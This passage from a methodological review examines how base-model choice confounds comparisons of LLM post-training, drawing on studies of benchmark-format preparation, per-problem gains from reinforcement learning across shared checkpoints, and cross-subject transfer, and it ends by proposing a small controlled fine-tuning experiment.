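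The shared structure also comes partly from how the bases were selected. Jin and colleagues began with five bases whose fine-tunes had similar patterns of scores and dropped Qwen2 7B because the other four fitted better without it. They say their causal conclusions apply only to those four.

### Training on the test task

Grouping models by base does not make the bases themselves comparable. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) argues that some base models score well because their developers prepared them for the kind of question in the test. A developer might add multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data, or choose the data mix that does best on popular benchmarks. This is legitimate, and it differs from training on leaked test questions.

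They tested 56 base models and fitted

accuracy = *a* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*,

where *C* is the compute used in pretraining, *c* is the point below which models only guess and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It was 7.3 points on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and 19.1 on grade-school mathematics.

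To correct for this, they fine-tuned all 56 models in the same way before testing them, with three passes over about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or about 600,000 mathematics problems, depending on the test. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests. As a check, they fine-tuned some of the older models for a single pass on the same data, which put them 8.6 and 22.3 points ahead of the same models without fine-tuning. When they then trained both groups further, those leads fell to 0.6 points.

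The correction can change which family looks best. Before it, Qwen 1.5 beat Llama 2 at equal compute, and Pythia did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three followed much the same trend. This is a cross of one recipe with 56 bases, and the recipe's effect depends strongly on the age of the base. Older models gained more, probably because newer ones had already had much of the same training, so the gains alone don't show that older models learn better.

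There is good evidence that the newer models' lead on MMLU came from familiarity with the multiple-choice format. When the researchers scored models by the probability they gave to each answer, without listing the options in the prompt, the newer models' lead was only 0.8 points. On two other tests, the newer models had almost no lead in the usual format but led by 11 to 12 points once the questions were rewritten as multiple choice.

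The mathematics result is harder to interpret. About 200 million tokens of worked problems can teach skill, so the newer models may have had a real advantage that fine-tuning then gave the older models too. Equal scores after the correction show that fine-tuning can easily supply the advantage, which is useful to know when choosing a base, but they don't show that the advantage was false.

### Many runs from one starting model

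Popular starting models allow a cleaner comparison because many teams have post-trained the same checkpoint. Duan collected eight such runs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, nearly all public. Duan then asked whether different runs improve on the same problems, focusing on those the starting model solved in fewer than about 10% of attempts.

The method is to split the runs into two halves, average the gains on each problem within each half, and correlate the averages. If *r* is that correlation, the reliability of the average over all the runs is

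*R* = 2*r*/(1 + *r*),

and √*R* is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any prediction made before training could be expected to reach. It was 0.89 for the distilled model and 0.90 for Qwen2.5-Math, counting only unrelated runs. A ceiling of 0.90 corresponds to halves that correlate at about 0.68.

A single run is much less predictable than the average. On the distilled model, the shared pattern accounted for 28% of one run's variance, and noise from sampling answers accounted for 5%. On Qwen2.5-Math, the figures were 36% and 7%. The remaining variance was specific to the run. Almost every recipe had only one run, so nobody can tell how much of that variance came from the recipe and how much from the random seed.

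Runs can seem to agree more than they do because they all correct Qwen2.5-Math's unreadable answers. Across all the rarely solved problems, the shared pattern explained 87% of a run's variance. That figure fell to 36% when Duan kept only problems where at least three quarters of the untrained model's responses had a final answer.

The gains from an existing run predict those from a new one better than anything measured on the starting model. Duan correlated each run's per-problem gains with those of one unrelated checkpoint, and with a prediction that combined the starting model's solve rate, the probability it gave to correct solutions and a larger model's solve rate. On the distilled model, the correlation was 0.52 with the checkpoint and 0.33 with the combined prediction. On Qwen2.5-Math, the figures were 0.34 and 0.17. Part of the checkpoint's correlation comes from a shared error, because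 a starting score that is too low by chance makes every run appear to gain on that problem. With separately sampled starting scores, the checkpoint's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than the best single predictor's 0.28 and 0.21. The same error affects any table that subtracts one base score from the scores of many fine-tunes.

On 152 problems that both starting models could sometimes solve, their average gains from post-training correlated at only 0.25, or about 0.3 after allowing for noise. Duan concludes that what post-training fixes depends on the base model and not on the problem.

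The two "base" models here share the same pretraining, however, because DeepSeek made its distilled model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The differences between their results come from the distillation, the different sets of recipes, or the output limits, which were 31,744 tokens for one and 3,072 for the other. The result is good evidence that a recipe's effect depends on the checkpoint it starts from, but that dependence shouldn't be credited to pretraining.

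### Public pairs beside controlled training

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning on one subject helps with others. They began with 466 models on Hugging Face that had at least ten likes and mentioned reasoning in their descriptions. They confirmed that 31 had been through reinforcement learning, chose 12 with published training data, and added other sizes to reach 18. They compared each with its own starting model on 16 tests. They also did controlled runs, training models themselves on 40,000 problems from a single subject each time. The table shows changes in accuracy, in points. All the controlled runs in it used mathematics.

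| Models | Trained subject | Other subjects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 public pairs, average | +2.9 | −3.2 | 6.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | +3.1 | −1.8 | 4.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, DAPO (a newer algorithm) | +4.0 | −1.3 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, GRPO | +6.5 | +1.4 | 5.1 |

The public models alone are weak evidence that gains fail to transfer. Their average gap seems to agree with the controlled runs, but it depends heavily on three of the 18 pairs, which have gaps of 24, 33 and 53 points. The other fifteen have an average gap of −0.1 points, after correcting one entry that was printed as −2.13 and should be −21.28. The median gap over all 18 is 2.5 points.

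The public models were also misleading about which subject improves most after training on code. In the controlled runs, the model trained on code improved most on code, but public models trained only on code improved by an average of 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on mathematics. The public averages include models built on Qwen2.5-Coder, apparently before any post-training, and two of those gained 25 and 30 points in the subject they were trained on. Much of that gain may come from the model learning to answer in the expected form.

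One team's finance models come close to a public example of crossing base models with recipes. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 3.8 points in finance and 27.9 elsewhere, while the one built on Qwen3 14B lost 3.6 and 5.4. Llama appears far more prone to forgetting, but the Qwen model is also larger and newer, which may explain some of the difference.

Hu and colleagues conclude from their own runs that poor transfer comes from reinforcement learning rather than the base model. The gap between the gain in mathematics, the trained subject, and the gain in other subjects is almost the same for both starting models. But Llama gained about 3 points more than the distilled model both in mathematics and in the other subjects, so its score outside mathematics rose while the distilled model's fell. At least in these single runs, whether training lowered scores outside mathematics depended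 on the starting model.

### From a public pattern to a small grid

One well-tested failure among public models is enough to refute a claim that a recipe always helps. Public models can suggest but not confirm a hypothesis about base models if each recipe appears mainly on one base, if one team made all the models that use a recipe, or if nobody knows how many attempts failed. Most leaderboard comparisons have at least one of these problems.

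The link that Jin and colleagues found between instruction following and mathematics is well suited to a controlled experiment. An experimenter could fine-tune Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on instruction data with no mathematics and, as a control, fine-tune separate copies on the same amount of ordinary conversation without detailed instructions. If instruction following rises by 30 points more than in the control on both base models, the estimated links imply that mathematics will rise by about 8 points more on Qwen than on Llama. With a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, three runs for each of the four combinations of base model and training data, or twelve trained models in total, would usually be enough to detect that difference.

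The experimenter should measure instruction following on a test unrelated to the training prompts, and score mathematics with both a strict checker and one that accepts a correct answer in any form. If Qwen's extra gain appears only under the strict checker, the training improved Qwen's formatting, not its mathematics.
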